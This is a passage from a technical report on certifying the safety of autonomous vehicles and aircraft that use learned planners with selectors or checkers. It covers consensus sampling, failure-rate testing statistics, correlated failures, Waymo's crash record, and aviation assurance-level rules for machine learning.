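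But it assumes that s models are safe on the given input, which can't be relied on when models share a blind spot. Suppose A also misses the cyclist and, like C, always proposes driving through. With five attempts, the system returns that manoeuvre 97% of the time and never returns either of B's safe ones. Setting s to 1 would make the system abstain in this scene, but then any single faulty planner could stop it from producing an output.

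The theorem therefore does not turn several mediocre models into a very reliable system. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a billion with five attempts, the s safest models would have to average one in five billion. The bound applies to each scene separately, so the combined system can fail less often than its members if they fail in different scenes. Showing that they do requires the same evidence about shared errors that any other selector requires.

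More attempts reduce abstention but weaken the bound on risk. How often the system abstains depends on the *overlap* between the safe models, which is the smallest probability any of them assigns to each output, summed over all outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9 to the power R. Bringing this limit below 1% takes 44 attempts, which allows 44 times the risk of the safe models.

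Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. Thirty trials without an unsafe image are consistent with a rate of up to 12%. The test was also easy, because the two safe sources were the same model and the unsafe source gave all its probability to its own image.

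Separately trained models may overlap very little, especially on long outputs. Two planners that build a trajectory from many small pieces could choose the same manoeuvre and still assign almost no probability to each other's exact path. Each model must also be able to calculate the probability of any candidate, including those from other models. The method suits short choices better, such as whether to stop or go, or which of a few advisories an aircraft system should issue.

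### How far each guarantee is from a failure rate

| | Randomised smoothing | Conformal prediction and risk control | Consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The change to the input is smaller than the certified radius | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | At least s of the k models are safe on this input |
| Failure it excludes | A small change to the input alters the answer | Errors exceed a chosen average rate | A minority of unsafe models controls the output |
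| Failure it allows | The same wrong answer for every noisy copy | More frequent errors in unusual conditions | An unsafe output that enough models would produce |
| Further evidence needed for a system failure rate | How often certified answers are wrong, and how often changes exceed the radius | How conditions differ from the calibration data, and how errors add up over an hour | How often too few models are safe, and how risky the safe ones are |

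Conformal prediction comes closest to guaranteeing a failure rate, because the error it bounds can be defined as an actual collision. It also depends most directly on conditions staying the same, so its guarantee no longer applies if fog appears that was absent from the calibration data. The theorems for smoothing and consensus still hold in fog but may be of little use. Smoothing may certify a wrong prediction that a foggy road is empty, and all the models in a consensus may miss the same cyclist.

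A system that uses any of these methods also needs a fallback for when it abstains. Kalai and colleagues count abstention as safe, which is reasonable for a program that can decline to produce an image. A moving car has to use its fallback, and if fog makes the system abstain more often, the car will make more emergency stops when drivers behind are least able to see it.

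## How much testing would demonstrate the gain?

None of these guarantees gives a failure rate for a complete car or aircraft. A developer could measure that rate directly by running the whole system and counting failures. For rare failures this takes so long that developers look for shortcuts, most of which depend on assumptions about independence.

### Three divided by the target rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour of use, independently of every other hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. As in the earlier test of 10,000 scenes, 95% confidence requires a test that a system with rate p would pass at most 5% of the time. So pn must be at least ln 20, which is about 3, and the test must run without a failure for

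n ≈ 3/p hours.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same rule for cars and calculate that 99.99% confidence raises the 3 to 9.2. One failure during the test raises it from 3 to 4.7 at 95% confidence. Applied to the FAA's limits, the rule gives these test times:

| Limit per flight hour | One aircraft flying continuously | 1,000 aircraft |
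|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 34 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The test in the last row takes 3 billion hours. The length of each test depends only on the target, so adding a selector does not shorten it, but it can make the system more likely to pass. A system whose true failure rate equals the target passes 5% of the time, one at half the target passes 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the target passes 74% of the time.

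Demonstrating the gain takes even longer. To have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that a selector halves the failure rate, a developer would need to run the system with and without it, each for about 36 divided by the original failure rate. If the original system caused one death per 100 million miles, that would be 3.6 billion miles for each version. Running both versions on the same scenes takes less testing. If the selector only ever removed failures, five scenes in which the original failed and the new version did not would be enough, and finding them would take about 10 divided by the original rate. But a selector can also add failures, as the false starts showed.

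Testing works well for modest targets. In the taxiing aircraft example, Pai gives the learned sign detector a limit of 2 failures in 10,000, because the pilot is still the main protection and a missed sign counts as a minor failure. About 15,000 independent trials without a failure would demonstrate that the detector meets this limit.

### Why the test is hard to shorten

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, examines several ways around this problem. One is to fix faults as they are found in testing and predict the final program's reliability from the rate of improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fault was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth.

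Butler and Finelli extended that trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Reaching it would require removing 23 faults from the program, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures are optimistic because they assume the trend continues unchanged to failure rates nobody has observed.

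Another approach is to test faster than real time, which helps if the system makes few decisions. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected wait of 1.3 years for the first failure at the target rate. A flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second, so with the same time per test, the expected wait is more than a million years.

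Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask what an assessor should believe after a clean test. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, then after T hours without a failure the probability of surviving another t hours is

T/(T + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 99% chance of running for another ten without failure, but only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion. A clean record supports predictions about shorter periods, and an assessor who wants to claim much more needs other grounds for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the most demanding requirements are often impossible to demonstrate.

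IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### What driverless fleets have logged

For cars, the usual comparison is with human drivers. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, showing a rate no worse than that would take 275 million miles without a death. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the research organisation RAND, estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that road testing alone could not demonstrate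 safety before cars went on sale.

Waymo has now driven that far, though mostly while carrying passengers rather than in testing before launch. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, about 51 million of them in the preceding three months. At its stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, the total passed 275 million in early July.

The demonstration Kalra and Paddock described requires driving those miles without a death, so the mileage alone does not provide it. Waymo's safety page does not count fatal crashes separately because the company says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. The page also combines miles driven by many software versions. Strigini defended the RAND calculation in a December 2025 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). He pointed out that the calculation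 assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

For more common crashes, Waymo's evidence is much stronger.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.03 per million, still far below the benchmark. Waymo had 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, against an expected 65, and 7 that injured a pedestrian, against an expected 93. The improvement was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

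Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the same areas, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

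The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human drivers include people who were drunk or distracted, so the results do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged for itself which crashes were serious enough for a police report. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.3 per million.

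According to The Verge Today, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the distance Americans drive each year. Waymo replies that precision depends on the number of crashes in the smaller group, not on its share of the national mileage. That answers the objection for injury crashes, of which Waymo has had about 180, but not for deaths. Another objection is that some of the cars are empty, so nobody inside can be injured. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy in empty cars too.

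Even a perfect comparison would not show how much selection contributes, because Waymo's record reflects the whole service, including the sensors, the planner, the onboard validation layer and the staff who advise cars remotely. Waymo publishes no results for the same cars without the validation layer.

### Testing the parts and multiplying

Testing the generator and the selector separately would take far fewer scenes than testing the complete system. Suppose the target is one dangerous trajectory in a million scenes. Testing the complete system takes 3 million scenes without a failure. If the developer instead showed that the generator and the selector each fail in at most one scene in 1,000, multiplying the two rates would give one in a million. Each test would need about 3,700 scenes, rather than the 3,000 needed for one result alone, because both results have to hold at once.

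Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that, in their most favourable case, showing that a car's perception system is safe enough takes 1.5 trillion correctly labelled camera images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. Using two independent perception systems would reduce this to about 52 million images.

The saving disappears if failures are even slightly correlated. With both failure rates at one in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01, the formula for joint errors given earlier yields

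0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.000999 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 failures in a million, 11 times the product. In Gottschalk and colleagues' example, the same correlation raises the requirement from 52 million images to about 37 billion.

They also measured error correlations between small networks that classified handwritten letters and photographs of objects. Two networks trained on the same letters had a correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate data reduced it to 0.58, while changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. These networks were wrong far more often than a car's perception could be. But if a correlation of 0.58 held at a failure rate of one in 1,000, adding a second network would reduce failures by less than half.

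Without evidence about dependence, the developer can safely bound the joint failure rate only by the smaller of the two components' failure rates. The components cannot fail together more often than either one fails, but the more reliable one might fail only when the other does. If each fails in one scene in 1,000, the developer can claim only one in 1,000 for the pair, so the selector adds nothing to certifiable reliability. If the selector's rate were one in 10,000, the developer could claim that rate for the pair, but the claim would rest on the selector alone.

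Measuring the correlation between the failures would save little testing. In this example, the correlation would have to be below about 0.001 to get most of the benefit of independence. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this at 95% confidence would take about 2.7 million joint tests, against 3 million for testing the pair directly. Even 2.7 million is optimistic, because if the failures really were independent, that many scenes would contain only about three joint failures, too few for a good estimate of the correlation.

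Butler and Finelli explain why no experiment avoids this. The probability of a joint failure adds directly to the system's failure rate, so it has to be as small as the target, and showing that something is that rare takes about 3 divided by the target rate in hours of testing. They imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours, while joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A developer who took this as proof of independence would claim about three failures in 10 billion hours, a rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

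Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence when failures are common enough to observe, but they cannot confirm it at the low failure rates aviation requires.

### Starting from a cautious belief

An assessor usually knows something about a system before road testing begins, for example from simulations or proofs about its checker. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses this knowledge without requiring the assessor to state a probability for every possible failure rate. The assessor states one or two limited beliefs, then uses the full set of probabilities that fits them and gives the least confidence in the result.

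Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, h. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability sits just above h. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than h is

0.9e^(−hn/100) / (0.9e^(−hn/100) + 0.1e^(−hn)).

This starts at 90% and reaches 95% after about 69 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts that figure with RAND's 275 million miles.

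The saving comes from the initial belief. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need 273 million miles, almost the same as with the classical method. The approach also doesn't make aviation's strictest limit, one in a billion, testable. With the same 90% belief scaled to that limit, the test would still take about 750 million hours.

If deaths occur during the test, the conservative calculation can also need more miles than the other methods. To show a rate 20% better than human drivers', the RAND study's method needs nearly 5 billion miles, over which about 43 deaths would be expected. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* finds that, with that many deaths, the conservative calculation needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others. This is because so many deaths are very unlikely if the rate is as low as the assessor first believed, and the conservative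 calculation makes the least favourable assumption about how low the assessor believed it to be.

An assessor's initial belief can rest on the assumption that a generator and a selector fail independently, even though the method itself does not assume this. If an assessor is 90% sure the car is safe because multiplying two separately tested error rates gives a very small number, the conclusion supported by 69 million clean miles still depends on that multiplication.

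The calculation also assumes that each mile is an independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative inference to cases where tests may not be independent. Their model has two unknowns, the overall probability that an execution fails and the probability that it fails when the previous one did. Suppose wrong decisions come in runs averaging 30, as when a planner making ten decisions a second misses a cyclist for three seconds. In this model, demonstrating a given error rate per decision then takes about 30 times as many error-free decisions as it would if errors were isolated.

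### Certificates that allow for dependence

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) measured dependence between AI agents and then calculated the reliability that could be claimed without assuming independence. The agents were language models that carried out retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. The first agent passed its work to the second, and ordinary program code marked each agent's result as right or wrong. The researchers kept the first agent's model fixed and varied the second's, running 6,000 tasks in each condition.

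| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 0.92 |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 0.75 |
| Different model, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 0.82 |

When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using different models reduced the association, but choosing them from different companies made no consistent further difference. The correlation of 0.75 is partly due to the second model being weaker and failing alone on many tasks.

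Some of the overlap may have arisen because the second agent received the first one's mistakes. But failures were also strongly associated in two other arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work. In another test, a stronger first agent failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent also failed on all 33. These agents fail much more often than would be acceptable in a car or aircraft, so the numbers do not apply to vehicles.

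Bhardwaj and colleagues offer two ways to certify a lower limit on reliability. If the complete system has run on every test task, the developer counts its successes and calculates an ordinary confidence bound. If only some combinations of components have run together, the developer uses the lowest reliability that any pattern of dependence consistent with the measurements would give.

In a test of the second method on 717 tasks, four agents that all had to succeed did so on 53.3% of the tasks. Measurements of single agents and pairs supported a lower bound of only 24.6% on this joint success rate, and adding measurements of every group of three raised the bound to 41.2%. By comparison, testing all four together gives an ordinary 95% lower confidence bound of about 50%.

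This method does not reduce the testing needed for one generator with one selector, because measuring how often the two fail together already tests the complete system. It could help with a generator and several checks if the developer has tested them only in smaller groups.

A developer might instead fit a mathematical model of dependence to the measurements, but Bhardwaj and colleagues show that when the model is wrong, more data can make the calculated floor less reliable. In their example, three components all succeed 33.0% of the time, while a standard model that matches every single and pairwise rate predicts 39.2%. A floor calculated from the model should be valid in 95% of studies, but in simulations it was valid in 36% of studies with 250 tasks and 1% of studies with 2,000, because more data narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong answer. Han's theory of correlated checks also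 represents dependence with one shared factor, so a good fit to pairs of verdicts would not justify using it to certify ten checks.

A company that monitors its fleet continuously will overstate its confidence if it stops counting as soon as the results look good. Bhardwaj and colleagues adapt a method that accounts for this. The company keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after each success and falls after each failure. It sets the steps so that the score cannot grow on average unless the success rate exceeds the required level. The chance that an inadequate system ever reaches a score of 20 is then at most 5%, however often the company checks it. If the permitted failure rate is p, each success can multiply the score by no more than 1/(1 − p), so reaching 20 still takes at least about 3/p trials.

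### Testing the generator and selector together

Testing the complete system doesn't require assuming that the planner and the selector fail independently. If both miss a cyclist and the car makes a dangerous decision, that counts as one failure. The result also includes the effect of drawing 16 candidates, any tendency to choose overrated ones, and what happens when the fallback takes over.

However, the result applies only to that system. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the tested model versions, arrangement of components and mix of tasks, so an upgraded model needs a new certificate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the software version the claim covers, and it requires some road testing of each new version. Drawing 64 candidates instead of 16 also counts as a change, unless the safety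 argument relies on a sound checker.

At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would need about 69 weeks with unchanged software to drive 275 million miles. If the company updated the software every six weeks, each version would cover only 24 million miles. Even if no one died, those miles would only show that the fatality rate was below about 12 per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the human rate. Injury crashes are common enough to check each version. Over the distance Waymo drives in a week, human drivers would have about 15 such crashes, and Waymo would have about three at its average rate.

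Replaying recorded scenes can preserve some of the earlier evidence. The new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the rate at which the new version's choice differs from the old one and is wrong. If the two versions choose different trajectories in one scene in 50, reviewers need to examine only those scenes. The developer still has to replay about 3/p scenes to show that wrong changes are rarer than p. Recordings also cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to the new trajectory.

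Simulation could supply the hours. Ten thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. But the developer would also have to show that the simulator produces the dangerous situations that occur on real roads, about as often and with realistic sensor data. If the simulator leaves out a type of event that causes one real failure per million hours, even a simulation with no failures cannot support a claim of one failure per billion hours.

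Testing also requires a way to detect each failure. Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether a program's answer is correct often takes longer than running the program. An automated critic is faster, but if it detects only a tenth of the failures, the developer needs ten times as many hours without a detected failure to support the same claim. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of hours is enough. A simulator and a critic derived from the same model as the driving software, as Waymo's are, may also share that software's flaws.

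## What evidence of independence do aviation and road-vehicle rules require?

Aviation requires failure rates so low that testing cannot confirm that components fail independently, so authorities also examine how engineers designed and built them. A developer who shows independence may give some components a lower assurance level. This matters for machine learning because aviation guidance so far covers learned components only at the lower levels.

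### How independence lowers an assurance level

Aircraft manufacturers commonly follow ARP4754B, a guideline for developing aircraft systems from the standards organisation SAE International. The FAA accepts this method for showing compliance but allows others. A component needs assurance level A if its failure would be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor.

Engineers first identify the components that must go wrong together to cause each failure condition. The FAA Software & AEH Conference's *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008) calls such a group a functional failure set. Its members can go wrong through random failures or development mistakes. A component that can cause the failure condition alone is assigned the full design assurance level. If several independent components must all go wrong, the developer has two options.

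| Failure condition | One component can cause it alone | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A for one component, at least C for the others | B for two components, at least C for any others |
| Hazardous | B | B for one component, at least D for the others | C for two components, at least D for any others |

Suppose a learned planner proposes manoeuvres to avoid high ground, and a checker rejects any that would fly the aircraft into it. The aircraft crashes only if the planner proposes a bad manoeuvre and the checker accepts it. If the two are independent, the checker could be assigned level A and the planner level C. However, no component may be assigned a lower level than its own failure would justify. If the planner could injure passengers with a violent turn that the checker does not look for, it might need level B.

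The options are conventions based on engineering judgement. An assurance level has no failure rate, so an applicant cannot multiply the rates of two level B developments to get level A. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the detailed procedure for assigning levels has moved to a companion document, ARP4761A, so an applicant's argument now depends on both ARP4754B and ARP4761A.

### Functional and development independence

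The aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada, the European Union and the United States spent the three years to April 2025 agreeing on how to examine claims of independence in large aircraft, because differences between them had slowed approvals. The resulting document, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, uses four kinds of independence from the industry guidelines.

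*Functional independence* means that two components have different intended behaviour, so a mistake in one set of requirements is unlikely to appear in the other. *Item development independence* means that engineers develop each component's software or hardware separately, so a coding mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other. For example, measuring an aircraft's height by air pressure and measuring it by radar are different functions. If two teams program the same pressure formula in different languages, their programs have only item development independence, and an error in the formula will affect both.

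The other two kinds help less with this problem. Process independence, such as having a second engineer review the work, makes mistakes rarer but does not protect against those the reviewer misses. Physical independence, such as routing cables along opposite sides of the aircraft, protects against fire or a burst tyre but not a design mistake.

The Certification Management Team does not accept two versions of the same requirement as functional independence, even if one is text and the other a diagram. It gives no numerical test of how different two functions must be. Simpler behaviour, fewer sensors and a different way of processing signals help establish independence.

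### How common-mode analysis tests the claim

A *common-mode analysis* looks for a single mistake that could defeat several supposedly independent components. For development mistakes, the authorities expect the applicant to go through four steps:

1. List the catastrophic failure conditions and the claims of independence that protect against them.
2. Identify where a mistake in requirements, design or implementation could defeat one of those claims, ignoring any existing protection.
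3. Work out which effects the existing protections would contain, and add further protection where it is feasible and would help.
4. Document the exposure that remains and justify it to the authority.

The applicant needs both *error minimisation*, which makes mistakes less likely, and *error tolerance*, which limits the harm from mistakes that remain. A level A development process provides error minimisation, but a design in which one mistake could disable both a function and its monitor is still unacceptable.

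Engineers can draw a fault tree of possible mistakes, but the authorities do not allow them to assign probabilities to those mistakes. A developer who had measured a correlation of 0.01 between a planner's errors and a scorer's therefore could not use that number in the tree. The measurement might still support the argument for independence, but the developer would also have to explain which shared mistakes could make both fail together and what would contain them.

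The analysis depends on dividing the system at the right level of detail. If engineers treat a flight computer as one block, they may miss a mistake that affects both its control laws and the monitor that checks them. If they divide it into individual filters and limiters, each part looks simple, and they may miss mistakes in how the parts interact. Likewise, if they draw a planner and scorer as one "neural network" block, they could miss that both use the same image encoder.

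Protection at a high level of the design usually covers more kinds of mistake. Using different compilers to translate source code into machine instructions protects against a compiler fault but not against a wrong requirement. Engineers may find it hard to write two different specifications for the control laws of aircraft that pilots fly through computers. The industry has instead used monitors that check the behaviour of the whole aircraft. A checker for a planner's trajectories works in much the same way.

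Complete tolerance may be impractical in the most complex systems. The authorities compare this with debris from a broken engine, which could reach another engine wherever engineers put the wiring. The applicant must reduce the exposure as far as practical and explain any that remains.

Service history, simplicity, extra testing and crew action can help justify the remaining exposure, but none of them counts as tolerance. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) shows that service history can be misleading, using the example of an Airbus A330 that landed at Taipei in 2020. Its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, which disabled the thrust reversers, ground spoilers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. No other case was known in more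 than 8.7 million flights with the software.

Authorities wrote these methods for conventional systems, so we must partly infer how they would treat a planner that proposes several manoeuvres. That treatment depends heavily on the selector.

### Sixteen samples from one network

The FAA defines redundancy as more than one independent means of performing a function. Sixteen samples from one network share its weights, training data, requirements and sensor inputs. An authority would probably treat them as one member of a functional failure set, so the network would need the full development assurance level for the failure condition.

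Identical mechanical parts can provide redundancy because they tend to break at different times. But running copies of the same software on the same inputs gives no protection against the software's own mistakes, as Ashmore and colleagues point out. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost after a numerical overflow shut down its active navigation unit. The backup, which ran the same software, had already shut down for the same reason. At NATS, which runs British air traffic control, a software fault stopped a flight data server and then its identical standby. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

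*Data diversity* gives copies of a program slightly different inputs, for instance from sensors at different points on the aircraft. The protection is limited because the sensors observe nearly the same situation. Random noise similarly makes a planner's samples differ, but it gives the planner no new information about the outside world.

Retrying after a rejection also has a precedent in *recovery blocks*, which Randell introduced in 1975. A program tests the result of one piece of code and runs an alternative if the result fails. In a trial on a naval command system of about 8,000 lines of code, this dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. It did not deal adequately with the other 57 even though the alternatives were different code, whereas a planner's samples all come from the same network.

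### A learned scorer trained on the same data

A scorer has a better claim to independence than another sample, particularly if a separate team chose its architecture and wrote its code. However, DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, warns that any work done before two versions diverge can introduce the same mistakes into both. For two networks trained on the same data, that work includes choosing what data to record, then recording and labelling it.

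Functional independence is also doubtful. If engineers train both the planner and the scorer to match recorded drivers, both learn the same requirement in different forms. The case for independence would be stronger if engineers trained the scorer to predict collisions from separately collected labels.

The authorities require particular care with monitors. The Certification Management Team calls it crucial that a mistake in the function not also affect the monitor or its response. If a planner and a scorer were both trained on recordings with few cyclists at night, the applicant would have to explain what else would detect a cyclist that both missed.

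DO-178C treats dissimilar software mainly as additional protection, because engineers usually cannot measure how dissimilar two versions are. Developers of learned components can at least count joint failures on labelled scenes, though not very rare failures, and these counts might help show independence. If the planner and scorer did not have separate data, inputs and requirements, an authority would probably treat them as one member.

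### A conventional checker with its own sensor

Suppose engineers instead write a short program that uses its own lidar to confirm that a trajectory leaves enough room to stop. This program has a different function from the planner, behaves more simply, and uses one sensor and its own signal processing, so it has all the features that the authorities associate with functional independence. It also uses no training data, so it can't share any with the planner.

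The checker's simplicity can also count as evidence if engineers can fully analyse and test the program under all foreseeable conditions. The Certification Management Team warns applicants not to divide a complex system into many small pieces and then call each piece simple. The analysis must therefore cover the checker, its lidar, the switch to the fallback and how they interact.

The applicant must also describe what the checker does not cover. For Bansal and colleagues' lidar checker, that would include crossing traffic and obstacles too low to detect at the necessary distance. An authority would also want to know the checker's delays, its detection thresholds and the operating conditions in which it does not work. Loss of function needs as much attention as wrong behaviour, because a checker that rejects every manoeuvre at the wrong moment could also cause an accident.

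| Possible shared mistake | Sixteen samples | Learned scorer, same data | Conventional checker, own sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the training data | Shared | Shared | Not shared |
| Fault in the network's code | Shared | Possibly shared, through common libraries | Not shared if the code is separate |
| Object missed by the planner's sensor | Shared | Shared if the scorer uses the same input | Shared only if the checker's sensor misses it too |
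| Wrong safety requirement | Shared | Probably shared | Possibly shared |
| Likely treatment | One member | One member unless the applicant shows otherwise | Two members, after common-mode analysis |

### Machine learning guidance stops at level C

No final aviation standard for machine learning exists yet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the standards committees have published drafts and provisional texts, while the FAA works case by case.

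| Text or process | Position in early December 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024, provisional | Machine learning that assists or works with people |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026 | General requirements for AI that assists or works with people |
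| ED-324/ARP6983, a joint industry standard | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning completed before use, up to level C |
| FAA issue papers | Agreed project by project | Initially, models that do not change after deployment |

EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA can still apply the material to an individual project through a document called a certification review item. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June, also covers operations where the human user is remote or absent.

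NPA 2025-07 would turn part of this work into formal specifications. EASA links it to the European Union's AI Act and expects it to maintain the present level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet published its responses to comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave its planned date as 2026.

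The joint standard has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page for the European half of the committee, still lists the standard as a draft. The committee also plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. The first edition would therefore exclude planners that learn by trial and error in simulation, such as the one Seong and colleagues retrained to avoid collisions.

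*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches. EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned components contain no level A or B items. It also will not lower a learned component's level simply because the component is part of a larger system. The standards committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

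The FAA prefers to learn from real projects, and has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, since the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Its evidence covered the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of the software.

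### What the texts say about monitors and groups of models

EASA is considering in-flight monitors as one possible means of compliance. It expects additional safety measures where developers cannot fully explain how a model works. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of EASA and the company Daedalean, covered monitoring and the division of assurance levels between a neural network and other components. Its example was a system that detects other aircraft in camera images.

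The draft joint standard defines a *machine learning constituent* as one or more models, together with their data processing, that engineers treat as a single entity for assurance. A planner and a learned scorer could together form one constituent, but the pair would then probably have one assurance level and get no credit for independence. A developer who put them in separate constituents could at least argue that the two are independent.

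The FAA emphasizes the deployed model more than the development process. It has told industry to expect requirements on, for example, the expected error, the confidence in that estimate, sensitivity to small input changes and data completeness. For best-of-N, the deployed function includes the number of candidates and the selector, so an FAA reviewer would probably want results for the complete procedure.

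EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, comes closest to giving explicit credit for checking. It suggests that an AI tool that an approved aviation organisation uses in its work may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. This principle resembles the argument for a sound checker, but the paper does not extend it to equipment that flies the aircraft.

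### What the level limits imply for selectors

Under these limits and ARP4754B's options, a learned planner and a learned scorer cannot each take level B for a catastrophic failure condition, because the guidance for learned components stops at level C. The remaining option is level A for one component and level C for the other, so the level A component has to be conventional. In practice, this means a verified checker with a fallback of the same level. This result is fairly clear, although no authority has confirmed it for best-of-N.

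A learned scorer might earn credit for a hazardous failure condition, where ARP4754B allows level C for each of two independent components. The developer would have to show functional and development independence between the two components, which will be difficult if they share training data.

EASA refuses to reduce a level "simply because" a component belongs to a larger system. These options may still be open, because ARP4754B grants the reduction for demonstrated independence. EASA's wording leaves some doubt, so an applicant would need to settle the question with EASA before relying on the reduction.

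ASTM's standard for run-time assurance, mainly for uncrewed aircraft, accepts a complex function that has not itself been assured, whereas ARP4754B requires at least development assurance level C for a contributor to a catastrophic failure condition. The developer of an airliner may therefore have to show much more about the planner itself than the developer of a small drone using the same approach.

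### Decomposition in road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. Aviation's levels run in the opposite order. Engineers set the ASIL based on how severe the possible harm is, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people could avoid it. *Functional Safety Decomposition* gives power steering, airbags and antilock brakes as examples of level D, and rear lights as an example of level A.

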